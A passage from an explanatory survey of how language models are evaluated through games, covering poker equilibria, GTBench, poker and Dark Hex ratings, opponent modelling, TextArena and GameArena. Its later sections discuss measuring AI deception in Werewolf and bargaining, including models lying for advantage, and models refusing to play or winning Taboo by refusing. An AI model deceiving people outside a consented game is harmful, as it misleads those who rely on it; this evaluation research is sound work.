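An information set is a group of states that a player can't tell apart. Suppose a player holds a queen and the opponent, who must hold a jack or a king, has just bet. Calling is right against a jack and wrong against a king, but the player has to choose in the same way in both cases. A strategy therefore gives one rule for each information set, not one for each state.

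A mixed strategy picks among actions at random, with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, any predictable choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, so the only safe strategy is to play each option with probability one third. In theory, chess players don't need to randomize, because the best move in a position stays best even if the opponent expects it.

Chance alone doesn't create a need for mixed strategies. Backgammon has dice, but both players see the board and every roll. A player can value each move by averaging over the rolls that might follow, and loses nothing by announcing the best one. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on which other hands the player would have bet, because the opponent uses the bet to infer what the player holds.

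### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either checks, which means passing, or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching the bet. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet, and the first player must then fold or call the bet. If both players check or someone calls a bet, the higher card wins the pot. The winner gains two chips if someone calls a bet and one chip if nobody does.

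Nobody should call with a jack or fold a king. For the remaining decisions, the first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for each value of $a$ between 0 and 1/3:

| Card | First player's opening | First player, facing a bet after checking | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet with probability $a$ | Fold | Bet with probability 1/3 | Fold |
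| Queen | Check | Call with probability $a + 1/3$ | Check | Call with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bet with probability $3a$ | Call | Bet | Call |

A bet with a jack is a bluff, since it can win only if the opponent folds. To see why the king has to come with exactly three times the probability, take a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet. Before the bet, the jack and the king were equally likely. If $a$ is above 0, Bayes' rule gives

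$$P(\text{King} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 3a}{\tfrac12 \cdot 3a + \tfrac12 \cdot a} = \frac34$$

A call then wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips otherwise, for an average loss of one chip. Folding also loses one chip, so the two choices are equally good for the second player. If the first player bluffed more often, the second player should always call with the queen, and if the first player bluffed less often, the second player should always fold it.

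The second player's probabilities have the same effect on the first player. With a jack, the first player loses one chip by checking. Betting loses two chips against a king and breaks even on average against a queen, which the second player folds two times in three, so betting also loses one chip on average.

Against this second player, the first player averages $-1$ chip with the jack, $-1/3$ with the queen and $+7/6$ with the king. The value of the game to the first player is therefore

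$$v = \tfrac13\left(-1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac76\right) = -\tfrac{1}{18}$$

chip per hand, whatever the value of $a$. Acting first is a small disadvantage.

Now take the strategy with $a = 1/3$, which bets every king and bluffs with one jack in three, and remove only the bluffs. A bet now always means a king. An opponent who notices this folds every queen and no longer loses an extra chip by sometimes calling. The first player's average loss doubles, from 1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand. If $u(\sigma, \tau)$ is the average result of strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\tau$, the exploitability of $\sigma$ is

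$$e(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

For the player who never bluffs, that is $-\tfrac{1}{18} - \left(-\tfrac19\right) = \tfrac{1}{18}$.

Against an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium, however, the same player still loses only 1/18, because betting and checking the jack are equally good. The player loses more only if the opponent exploits the missing bluffs. Never bluffing is a mistake only if the first player still bets with strong cards. With $a = 0$, the first player never opens with a bet when holding a jack or a king, so the opponent learns nothing from a check.

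### GTBench and its explanation

Kuhn poker is one of the ten games in GTBench, the 2024 suite by Duan and colleagues. Four of the games have no randomness or hidden information: tic-tac-toe, Connect 4, Nim and Breakthrough, a race between two sets of pieces. The other six are Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, a blind auction, a negotiation, Pig and the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

In most games, the main opponent was a tree search that ran 1,000 simulations. In the prisoner's dilemma it was tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each pairing played 50 matches, and each side went first in half of them. The result is the normalised relative advantage

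$$\text{NRA} = \frac{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{opponent}}}{S_{\text{model}} + S_{\text{opponent}}}$$

where each $S$ is a player's total score over the matches. If a model wins 60% of its matches and loses the rest, its NRA is 0.2.

Every model scored about −1 against the tree search on the four games without chance or hidden information. On the other six, scores were mostly close to 0, and GPT-4 did better than the search at Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues concluded that models fail in deterministic games with complete information but are competitive in probabilistic ones. They attributed the failures to the strength of the search, which plays small board games almost perfectly, and grouped the other six games together because they involve randomness.

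The models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now outdated, but the explanation still matters because it concerns what such games measure. The first half of the explanation seems right, because a careful player can always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a score near −1 there reflects bad play as well as a good opponent.

The second half is much weaker, because a score near 0 was easy to get. In the prisoner's dilemma it was almost guaranteed. Tit-for-tat copies every betrayal one round later, so however the model plays, the two players' totals can never differ by more than the payoff gap from a single round. In win-or-lose games, luck and the small sample make the result imprecise. With 50 matches between equal players, the NRA has a standard error of about 0.14, so a score of 0 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.28 to 0.28.

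Another problem with Kuhn poker is that GTBench scores zero-sum games by wins, not chips. If each match is a single hand, a strategy that loses chips can still score well. For example, a player who bets or calls at every opportunity against the equilibrium strategy with $a = 1/3$ wins 58% of hands, averaged over both seats. This gives an NRA of about 0.17, but the player loses a ninth of a chip per hand because the wins are mostly small pots that the opponent gives up, while the losses are mostly large ones.

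The ratings from matches between models also suggest that the Kuhn results are a poor measure of skill. Mistral-7B, the smallest of the six models rated, scored higher than GPT-4 at Kuhn poker (1,516 to 1,480) but more than 300 points lower at Breakthrough.

Liar's Dice is the clearest counterexample to the explanation. Players hide their dice and make claims about the total, yet models scored close to −1. Duan and colleagues argue that the two-player version has so little randomness that it resembles a game of complete information. But even with one die each, there are 36 equally likely rolls, while Kuhn poker has only six possible deals, so the amount of randomness can't explain the different results. The tree-search opponent may have been weaker at Kuhn poker, which requires mixed strategies that plain tree search isn't designed to produce.

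### Later models against near-equilibrium poker

A better test needs a strong opponent, a score in chips and a way to remove luck. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) provides all three for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of the most popular poker game. Both players start each hand with forced bets called blinds, the larger of which is the big blind. Each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards follow in stages. There is a round of betting before the first three shared cards and after each stage, and a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack.

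The opponent, GTO Wizard AI, is a commercial program that approximates equilibrium play. Over 150,000 hands, it beat Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Provost and colleagues say a strong professional usually wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands against human opponents.

Each model played 5,000 hands without tools, with both stacks reset to 200 big blinds before each hand. The results were adjusted with AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck. AIVAT uses GTO Wizard AI's known strategy to calculate how it would have played every hand it might have held, and corrects the result for lucky cards and actions. This cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so the test needs roughly a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

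| Player (March 2026) | Luck-adjusted result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | −30.4 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | −85.7 |
| Folds at every opportunity | −64.6 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | −173.1 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | −301.7 |

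All figures are in big blinds per 100 hands. The second column shows how misleading 5,000 hands can be, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished well ahead of a program that was outplaying them. Even the adjusted figures for the top three are too close to rank, because their standard deviations are between 3 and 4.4.

GPT-4, which had seemed competitive at Kuhn poker, lost more than twice as fast as a player who folds at every opportunity. So the contrast in GTBench between games with and without chance largely disappears once the opponent is strong and the score accounts for luck. The best models of March 2026 still lost, but only about an eighth as much as GPT-4.

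Some of the remaining errors came from misreading cards rather than from wrong beliefs about the opponent. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched. It once called the queen of diamonds and nine of spades a suited hand, which overstates the hand's chance of making a flush. GPT-4 made cruder errors, such as reading a board with three fives as five of a kind.

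Other errors were strategic. When GPT-5.3 was in the big blind and faced a raise, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. This is the same mistake as betting only with a king in Kuhn poker. An opponent who sees the reraise can fold all but the strongest hands.

### What playing against an equilibrium leaves out

Provost and colleagues distinguish two types of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses chips even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that equilibrium play does use, but at the wrong rate. Rock-paper-scissors allows only the second type. Someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who plays each move equally often, but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern and plays paper.

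GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes. The figures in the table therefore don't measure exploitability. A model that loses 16 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI might lose far more to an opponent that had studied its play. Provost and colleagues think this is likely, because the models mix their actions much less than GTO Wizard AI and seem to consider one hand at a time rather than the whole range of hands they or the opponent could hold.

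That inference is plausible, but the prompt weakens it by telling each model to maximise its expected winnings against a solver that tries to approximate an equilibrium. Against a fixed equilibrium opponent, mixing brings no benefit, because all the actions that the equilibrium mixes between are worth the same. A model that always took one of them would be following its instructions. Testing whether models can protect themselves would require telling them that the opponent may adapt, and then supplying one that does.

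Measuring exploitability exactly is impractical in full-size poker because it requires the model's action probabilities at an enormous number of information sets. Training an opponent to beat the model would give a lower bound on its exploitability. Kuhn poker has only 12 information sets, six for each player, so the exact calculation is easy. A tester could ask the model for a decision at each one several hundred times, estimate its action probabilities and work out the best reply. However, a model could pass from memory because the solution is widely published, so the test would need altered cards or bet sizes.

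Distance from equilibrium is also a poor measure of quality outside two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. GTBench reports regret, which is how much better a player could have done with another strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, CodeLlama had lower regret than GPT-4 because it betrayed its partner more often, even though the combined sentence is shorter when both players stay silent.

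### Poker in Game Arena

In Game Arena, models play the same form of poker against each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), the Google DeepMind post that launched the poker benchmark, describes it as a test of inferring opponents' hands and adapting to their style under uncertainty.

To reduce the effect of luck, the platform plays every match of 100 hands twice, with the same random seed but the seats exchanged, so a model that received strong cards in one match faces them in the other. Softmax, which runs separate poker games for language models, does the same with pairs of hands from one shuffled deck.

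Duplication can't cancel all the luck. If one model folds a hand at the start and the other plays it to the end, a lucky last card affects only the second. Plomecka and colleagues find that accounting for the mirrored pairs narrows the confidence intervals for poker by only about 10%. This is much smaller than AIVAT's threefold reduction, although the comparison is inexact because one figure concerns ratings and the other chips.

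The poker ratings cover 28 models and include matches up to 8 October 2026, so they omit some of the newest models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, but the intervals of all three overlap. Gemini 3.5 Flash is last, at 0 by definition.

Most models have similar poker ratings. Under the rating formula, GPT-6 Astra should finish ahead of 14th-ranked Grok 4.5 in about 65% of matches. In chess, the top model's expected score against the middle one is 99%. The gap is smaller in poker either because the models differ less in skill or because 100 hands leave a lot to luck, and probably for both reasons.

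A model can rank high on this list and still be easy to exploit. In a rock-paper-scissors league where most players favour rock, a player who always chooses paper will finish at the top, though anyone who always chooses scissors would beat them every time. The equilibrium player, who can't be exploited at all, will break even with everyone and finish in the middle. Poker is less extreme, because an equilibrium player does profit from opponents' expected-value mistakes. But the model that wins the most against the 27 others isn't necessarily the least exploitable.

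The matches between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest how this could happen. Sol won 118 of their 200 matches. In 20 published transcripts, Opus 5 bet or raised in 49.6% of its actions, compared with 29.4% for Sol, which mostly checked and called. Opus 5 may have bluffed too often, and Sol may have won by calling those bluffs. If so, Sol's passive style might earn fewer points against an opponent that bet only with strong hands. The action counts can't confirm this, because they don't include the cards the models held.

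The rating also depends only on which model finished each match ahead, so a one-chip lead counts as much as a lead of ten thousand. As in single-hand Kuhn poker, a model could win more matches than it loses and still lose chips overall, although the effect is probably much smaller over 100 hands.

### Dark Hex: hidden information without chance

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken path. Dark Hex has the same aim, but neither player sees the other's stones. A player discovers an opposing stone only by trying to place one in the same cell. In Game Arena's version, the player then tries another cell.

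All the uncertainty comes from the opponent's choices, because there are no dice or cards. Suppose a player thinks the opponent's only stone is equally likely to be in any of 15 cells. If the player successfully places a stone on one of them, the probability for each of the others rises from 1/15 to 1/14. If the attempt fails, the player knows exactly where the opponent's stone is. In real games the probabilities are less even, because good players favour cells that help a path or block one. Stones never move, so anything a player learns stays true. Softmax's *fog of war boards*, which uses a variant with different rules for revealing cells, calls belief tracking "the whole skill" for this reason.

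The ratings suggest otherwise for Game Arena's version:

| Model | Poker rating (place among 28) | Dark Hex rating (place among 39) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 (1st) | 241 (18th) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 (2nd) | 316 (8th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 (3rd) | 458 (3rd) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 (4th) | 213 (22nd) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 353 (11th) | 544 (1st) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 (28th) | 402 (5th) |
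| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not rated | 515 (2nd) |

Each game has its own scale, so only the rankings are comparable across columns. In Dark Hex, the intervals for the top two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Carbon, overlap.

If both games mainly measured how well models handle hidden information, models should rank similarly in both. For the 28 models with both ratings, the rank correlation is only about 0.26, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Leaving out Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most extreme case, raises it to about 0.38. For the same 28 models, the correlation between Dark Hex and chess, which has no hidden information, is about 0.80.

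In practice, Dark Hex seems to behave more like a board game than like poker. This partly matches the ratings that researchers gave the games for Plomecka and colleagues. They rated Dark Hex 4.25 out of 5 for planning and 3.25 for reasoning about beliefs, and poker 2.93 for planning and 4.93 for reasoning about beliefs. But only four of them rated Dark Hex, and they didn't agree closely. Luck in the poker results could also lower poker's correlation with any other game.

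Two changes would show how much of a Dark Hex result is due to beliefs about the hidden stones. First, the same models could play ordinary Hex on the same board, and the difference in results would show how much hiding the stones hurts each model's play. Second, because the harness tracks every stone, a tester could ask the model during play how likely each cell is to be occupied and compare its answers with the actual board.

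## Modelling other players: bargaining, deception and teamwork

Opponent modelling means inferring how a particular player behaves and choosing actions accordingly. The same ability helps with partners. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent without modelling them, but it can win less against a weak opponent than a strategy that exploits their mistakes.

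Suppose that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who always chooses paper earns on average

$$\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14(-1) = \tfrac14$$

point per round. The equilibrium player, who chooses each option a third of the time, earns nothing on average, as against any opponent. Over 100 rounds, always choosing paper earns 25 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so a tester can easily tell the two players apart. Over ten rounds, it earns 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.6, and luck hides most of the difference.

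Psychologists often use stories to study a related ability, theory of mind. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Researchers have given language models many questions of this kind, but answering static questions about other minds doesn't show whether a model would use its answer when choosing a move.

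Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another player "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt to that player "functional" theory of mind. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret per round,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward of the best response to that opponent.

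In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same choice every time. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round. Random play has a regret of 1, and a simple learning program that keeps a table of results had a regret of 0.08. A later model, Llama 3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 when told what the opponent was about to play. Van Duijn and colleagues class this as another knowing-doing gap.

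Prediction scores can also underestimate how well a model plays. A small reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, adapted to the fixed opponents slightly better than the learning program did, but predicted only 63.7% of their moves when asked. Against an opponent that responded to its moves, the model's regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the learning program.

### Changing the opponent

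A good result against one opponent doesn't show that a player has modelled that opponent. A model that always plays paper out of habit earns just as much from the rock-heavy player as one that has noticed the pattern. The way to tell them apart is to change the opponent's strategy, for example to one that plays scissors half the time:

| Player | Average against rock-heavy opponent | Average against scissors-heavy opponent |
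|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium player | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Player who adapts | Approaches +0.25 | Approaches +0.25 |

Only the player who adapts does well in both columns. The tester has to keep everything else the same, including the instructions, and allow enough rounds for the player to notice the pattern.

Riemer and colleagues propose a measure of how well a game suits this test. It is the average regret from playing the best response to one opponent against another drawn from the same pool. If one opponent in the pool always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, the average is 1 point per round. If each plays its favoured option only half the time, as in the table, the average falls to 0.25. If a single strategy is best against everyone in the pool, the average is 0 and the game can't test whether a player adapts.

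Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's strategy partway through an iterated prisoner's dilemma and measured how many rounds the player took to recover. The design is sound in principle, but one of the switches, from an opponent that always cooperates to one that always defects, doesn't change the best response. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against the first opponent, and 1 instead of 0 against the second. Switching from tit-for-tat to constant defection would be a better test, because cooperating earns more over a long game against tit-for-tat but not against constant defection. The results are weak evidence about people and models, since only ten people took part and the text and the table disagree about who adapted faster.

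A large pool of opponents makes it harder to succeed with a fixed strategy. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) assembled 43 programs, some deliberately weak, and scored players on both their average winnings and their exploitability. They measured both because a player who exploits an opponent usually becomes exploitable too. For example, always choosing paper beats an opponent who always chooses rock, but loses to one who chooses scissors. Several learning methods, including one based on a language model, found good counter-strategies but lost to the best programs in the pool.

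More recent models do much better than those Riemer and colleagues tested. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 programs, some of which adapted to their opponent. A player could fully exploit any of these programs by working out its pattern. Without any scaffold, leading models won more often than people did, and against more complex programs. One fixed habit is unlikely to explain the result because the patterns differed, and equilibrium play would win only a third of rounds. This is good evidence that current LLMs can model an opponent over a long run of simple, repeated choices. Most games in the benchmark suites give a model far fewer chances to observe a particular opponent, and many involve conversation.

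### TextArena and its skill labels

TextArena covers the widest range of such games. Guertler and colleagues report that the first release has more than 57 games, although about 20 of those in their tables were not yet fully working. The single-player games are mostly puzzles such as Sudoku, Minesweeper and Wordle. The two-player games include chess, Kuhn poker, Stratego, debates and negotiations. Games for larger groups include Liar's Dice, Diplomacy and Secret Mafia, in which some players have hidden roles.

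Developers can run the games on their own computers or enter a model in online play, where it plays other models and people. By publication, 283 models had taken part, 64 of them hosted by the platform. Results update a live ranking based on TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games with varying numbers of players. All human players share one entry, called "Humanity". This lets readers compare models with people, but its rating depends on who visits the site, and a model can't learn an individual person's habits from a shared label.

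The platform also reports ten "soft skills". Three of them directly concern other players: theory of mind, persuasion and bluffing. The other seven are adaptability, memory, logic, planning, estimating uncertainty, recognising patterns and thinking spatially. The designers tag each game with the skills they think it requires, usually no more than five, and give each tag a weight. A model's score for skill $k$ is then a weighted average of its scores in the tagged games:

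$$S_k = \frac{\sum_g w_{gk} R_g}{\sum_g w_{gk}}$$

Here $R_g$ is the model's score in game $g$ and $w_{gk}$ is the weight of skill $k$ in that game. Kuhn poker, for example, has tags for strategic planning, theory of mind, bluffing and uncertainty estimation. Any improvement at Kuhn poker raises a model's scores for all four skills, even if the model has only learned to stop calling bets with a jack, the lowest card.

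Guertler and colleagues name deception among the abilities that their games test, and their closest label for it is "bluffing". That label reflects the designers' opinion of what a game demands, and a winning score doesn't show that a model bluffed. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player can follow an equilibrium strategy without ever bluffing. Losses are also hard to interpret. The researchers note that results depend partly on whether a model understands the rules and the format, and that some reasoning models reveal their cards or roles during play.

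The tags are debatable. The two-player blind auction and the simple two-player negotiation have the bluffing tag, but the larger-group blind auction and negotiation games do not. Diplomacy, a game famous for broken promises, doesn't have it either.

To show that a score measures deception, a tester could count the false statements or misleading bets in the games, check whether other players believed them, and see whether those beliefs changed the result. The tester could also compare the game with a version in which players can't deceive each other, for instance because all roles are public. If the model's ranking barely changes, deception had little effect on it.

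Nobody yet has a good idea of what the top of such a scale would look like. In IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?*, Guertler says that superhuman chess programs exist but reports never having seen a superhuman negotiator, and adds, "We don't even know what that would look like."

### GameArena: people as the other players

Hu and colleagues built GameArena, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, to find out how a model reaches its result as well as whether it wins. The other player in each of its three games is a person, and each game targets particular kinds of reasoning:

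| Game | What happens | Reasoning it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Akinator | The person thinks of an object, and the model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions | Deductive: narrowing down the possibilities from known facts |
| Taboo | The person tries to make the model say a secret word, while the model tries to guess the word without saying it | Abductive: finding the likeliest explanation for incomplete clues |
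| Bluffing | The person makes a true or false statement, and the model asks up to five questions before judging it | Inductive: drawing a conclusion from observations that may be unreliable |

All three also target multi-hop reasoning, or combining several pieces of information. In one example of Bluffing, the person claimed to have been to space and described the training as sitting "in a spinny thing with really strong g force". The model correctly judged the claim false. The game tests whether a model can detect a lie, while TextArena's bluffing label mostly refers to telling one.

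To extract the steps, the researchers replayed each finished transcript to the model one turn at a time, with the original instructions and settings. At each turn in Akinator and Taboo, they asked it for a ranked list of candidates. In Bluffing, they asked for a verdict on a five-point scale from true to false. They used the lists to calculate how early the right answer appeared, how often it was included and its final rank.

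They also measured how evenly each Akinator question divided the model's previous list:

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{|n_{\text{yes}} - n_{\text{no}}|}{n}$$

A question that splits ten candidates into five and five has a disparity of 0, and an eight-two split has a disparity of 0.6. The five models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62, so a typical question split the list roughly 78 to 22. Such a question yields about 0.75 bits instead of the ideal 1 bit. Twenty of them can single out one object among about 33,000, compared with about a million if every question halved the list.

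These lists are weaker evidence about the model's reasoning during play, because a model that produces a list on request may not have used one when it chose its question. As the rock-paper-scissors results showed, a model can state a good prediction and fail to act on it, or play well while stating a poor one.

Between July and September 2024, paid participants completed 2,240 sessions. Each session used one of five sets of instructions that an automatic procedure had optimised. These are the win rates:

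| Model | Akinator | Taboo | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 61% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 61% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 67% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 62% | 44% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2% | 66% | 0% |

For most models, win rates varied by more than ten percentage points between sets of instructions, so the order of the top four is uncertain. Mistral scored zero in Bluffing partly because it often failed to give a verdict before the game ended. In Taboo, it was almost level with the winner. Hu and colleagues explain that a model can win that game by refusing to answer, since it then never says the secret word. Claude worked out the word soonest, after 1.6 rounds on average according to the replayed transcripts, but didn't win more games than the others.

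GameArena compares its platform with Chatbot Arena, where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. It counts 86.9% of GameArena sessions as useful, meaning that the person finished the game and reported the result, while only 4% of Chatbot Arena conversations included a vote. This comparison favours GameArena because its players were paid and Chatbot Arena's voters were volunteers. In a separate, fairer study, 100 people tried both, and over 70% liked the games while 45% liked the voting.

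The two platforms also rank models somewhat differently. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, the Akinator and Bluffing win rates each put seven in the same order as Chatbot Arena, and the Taboo win rate put six in the same order. The rankings based on replayed steps in Akinator and Taboo agreed with Chatbot Arena on eight pairs, but a random order would match at least that many about 12% of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers as a whole and may reward an attractive style, but five models are too few to confirm this.

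### Bargaining, Word Association and Coin Game

Kaggle's Game Arena has three games in which the models' dealings with each other matter more than the board. In Bargaining, two models divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each has its own private value for every type of item. They take turns to propose a division and can send messages, and either can accept the other's latest offer. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. Suppose the pool and the values are as follows:

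| Item | Number in pool | Value of each to A | Value of each to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hat | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Basketball | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If both describe their values honestly, A could take the hats and B the rest, for 6 and 10 points, the largest possible total. But A could pretend to want the books, then offer to give them up in return for the basketball. A would then get 7 points and B 6, so the lie gains A one point and loses B four. To negotiate well, A has to infer what B wants, and B has to judge whether to believe A's messages.

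As in poker, the ratings by Plomecka and colleagues are based only on which model finished ahead, presumably by comparing the two payoffs. If so, the honest deal counts as a loss for A, while walking away with nothing counts as a draw. A model that makes generous deals that benefit both sides could be rated below one that often fails to reach any agreement. The rating would then measure whether a model gets more than the other side, which is only part of negotiating well.

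Gemini 4 Carbon leads Bargaining with a rating of 317, followed by GPT-5.5 with 274. Claude Opus 5 is only 30th of 39, although it ranks sixth or seventh in four of the board games. It may be worse at modelling a negotiating partner, or it may just have treated the game as easy and so reasoned less. In the published transcripts of its matches, Opus 5 wrote an average of 968 tokens of reasoning per turn in Bargaining, compared with 11,968 in Four in a Row. GPT-5.6 Sol, which beat it 8 to 2 with 12 draws, wrote about twice as much in Bargaining as Opus 5 did.

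Word Association resembles the party game Codenames. Two teams of two face a grid of 25 words. One member of each team, the Cluemaster, knows which words belong to which team and gives a one-word clue and a number. The other, the Guesser, has to pick out that many of the team's words. One word is an "assassin", and a team that picks it loses at once. "Key, 2" seems a good clue for PIANO and LOCK, but it is risky if MAP is the assassin, because maps also have keys. The Cluemaster has to predict which words the Guesser will connect with "key", and the Guesser has to work out which words the Cluemaster meant.

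In Coin Game, two teammates move around a grid collecting coloured coins. Each has a preferred colour, and the team gains from coins in either member's colour and loses heavily from the opposing coins. They can't talk, so each has to infer the other's intentions from its moves. A teammate that walks past a red coin to reach a blue one is probably collecting blue. The other team plays on a separate, hidden board, and the platform compares the totals. Players can therefore benefit from modelling their partner but not their opponents.

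Both teammates are always copies of the same model, which probably makes Word Association easier. If the Cluemaster associates "key" with PIANO and LOCK more strongly than with MAP, its copy probably does too. The Cluemaster can therefore choose a good clue by predicting its own guesses, without modelling a different player. Coin Game may be different, because copies that reason alike might both go for the same coin when they should split up.

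Riemer and colleagues recommend Codenames for testing adaptation, but only when the partners vary, and here each model is paired only with a copy of itself. Mixed teams would test adaptation. If a Claude model did well with its own copy but badly with a Gemini model that was equally good with its own, much of the Claude model's success with its copy would have come from shared associations.

The models' ratings raise a further doubt about the "social" label for these games, because a model's rank in chess predicts its rank in a social game about as well as its rank in another social game does. The researchers who rated the suite for Plomecka and colleagues gave Bargaining, Coin Game and Word Association between 3.9 and 4.1 out of 5 for social reasoning, and chess 0.7. For the 37 models rated in all four games, the rank correlations among the three social games are 0.57, 0.70 and 0.74. Their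 correlations with chess are 0.64 for Bargaining, 0.74 for Coin Game and 0.79 for Word Association. If a common social ability largely determined the results, the social games should correlate more strongly with each other than with chess. General ability, or effort spent on reasoning, could produce the similar correlations. Social skill may still matter in each game, but the models' ratings don't isolate it.

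### Werewolf, Avalon and Diplomacy

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, some players have secret roles and try to mislead the others, who try to expose them by talking and voting. Diplomacy has no hidden roles, but its players negotiate alliances that nobody has to honour. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and machine reasoning, lists deception detection, role inference, coalition formation and negotiation as the abilities that such games are meant to assess.

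A win rate in these games is hard to interpret without a baseline. In a simple form of Werewolf, two werewolves play against six villagers. The werewolves kill one villager each night, and the survivors vote one player out each day. The villagers win if they remove both werewolves, and the werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers. If every vote is random, the werewolves win about 77% of games, so a model that wins 77% of its games as a werewolf may not have deceived anyone. Special roles, such as a villager who can check another player's identity, change the baseline, so testers have to calculate it for the exact rules they use.

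The result also depends on the other players. A clumsy liar can win because the villagers reason badly, or because a fellow werewolf argues well. Game Arena's separate ratings for the two roles partly distinguish lying from detecting lies, but they don't separate a player's contribution from its team's. To do that, a tester could try different models in one seat while keeping the models in the other seats fixed, and replay many games with the same roles. Changing the other models afterwards would show whether the player adapts to them or uses the same story every time.

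### When a model may decline to lie

Companies train their models to be honest, and that training may affect how a model plays a game. A model told that it is a werewolf may confess, avoid the question or refuse to play. A low score may therefore mean either that the model can't deceive the other players or that it is unwilling to.

Differences in how often models deceive and how well they do it can cancel out in the overall win rate. Suppose one model lies in every game as a werewolf and wins 60% of them. Another lies in two thirds of its games and wins 80% of those, but confesses in the rest and wins only 20%. Its overall win rate is also 60%, though it is the more effective liar. The 80% is the relevant figure for judging what the second model could do if it chose to deceive, and the two thirds is how often it does deceive.

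Refusing to answer doesn't always lower a model's score. In GameArena's version of Taboo, a model that refuses can win because it never says the secret word. In Werewolf, a model playing a werewolf would usually be eliminated for refusing to speak, because silence looks suspicious. A leaderboard that combines such games could reward a model for refusing in one and penalise it in another, without measuring deception in either.

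Testers could make the scores easier to interpret by reporting confessions and refusals separately and giving the win rate for the remaining games. That win rate would still be an imperfect measure of skill, because a model might agree to lie only when the lie is easy. Testers could also state in the instructions that all players have agreed to a game in which lying is allowed. If a model's win rate then rises sharply, its earlier losses were mostly due to reluctance.

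Poker is a useful comparison because players can bluff by betting, without saying anything false. A model that bluffs well at poker but confesses in Werewolf can evidently exploit an opponent's beliefs, so it probably confesses because it avoids making false statements. A model that never bluffs in either game is harder to judge, because it may fail to identify the advantage or may treat a misleading bet as a kind of lie.

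## Learning unfamiliar rules and improving with practice

In most of the games described so far, the model either reads the rules or already knows them. Some newer benchmarks leave the rules out, and one has the model play the same game repeatedly to test whether it improves. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) describes a small text game that helps explain how these tests differ.

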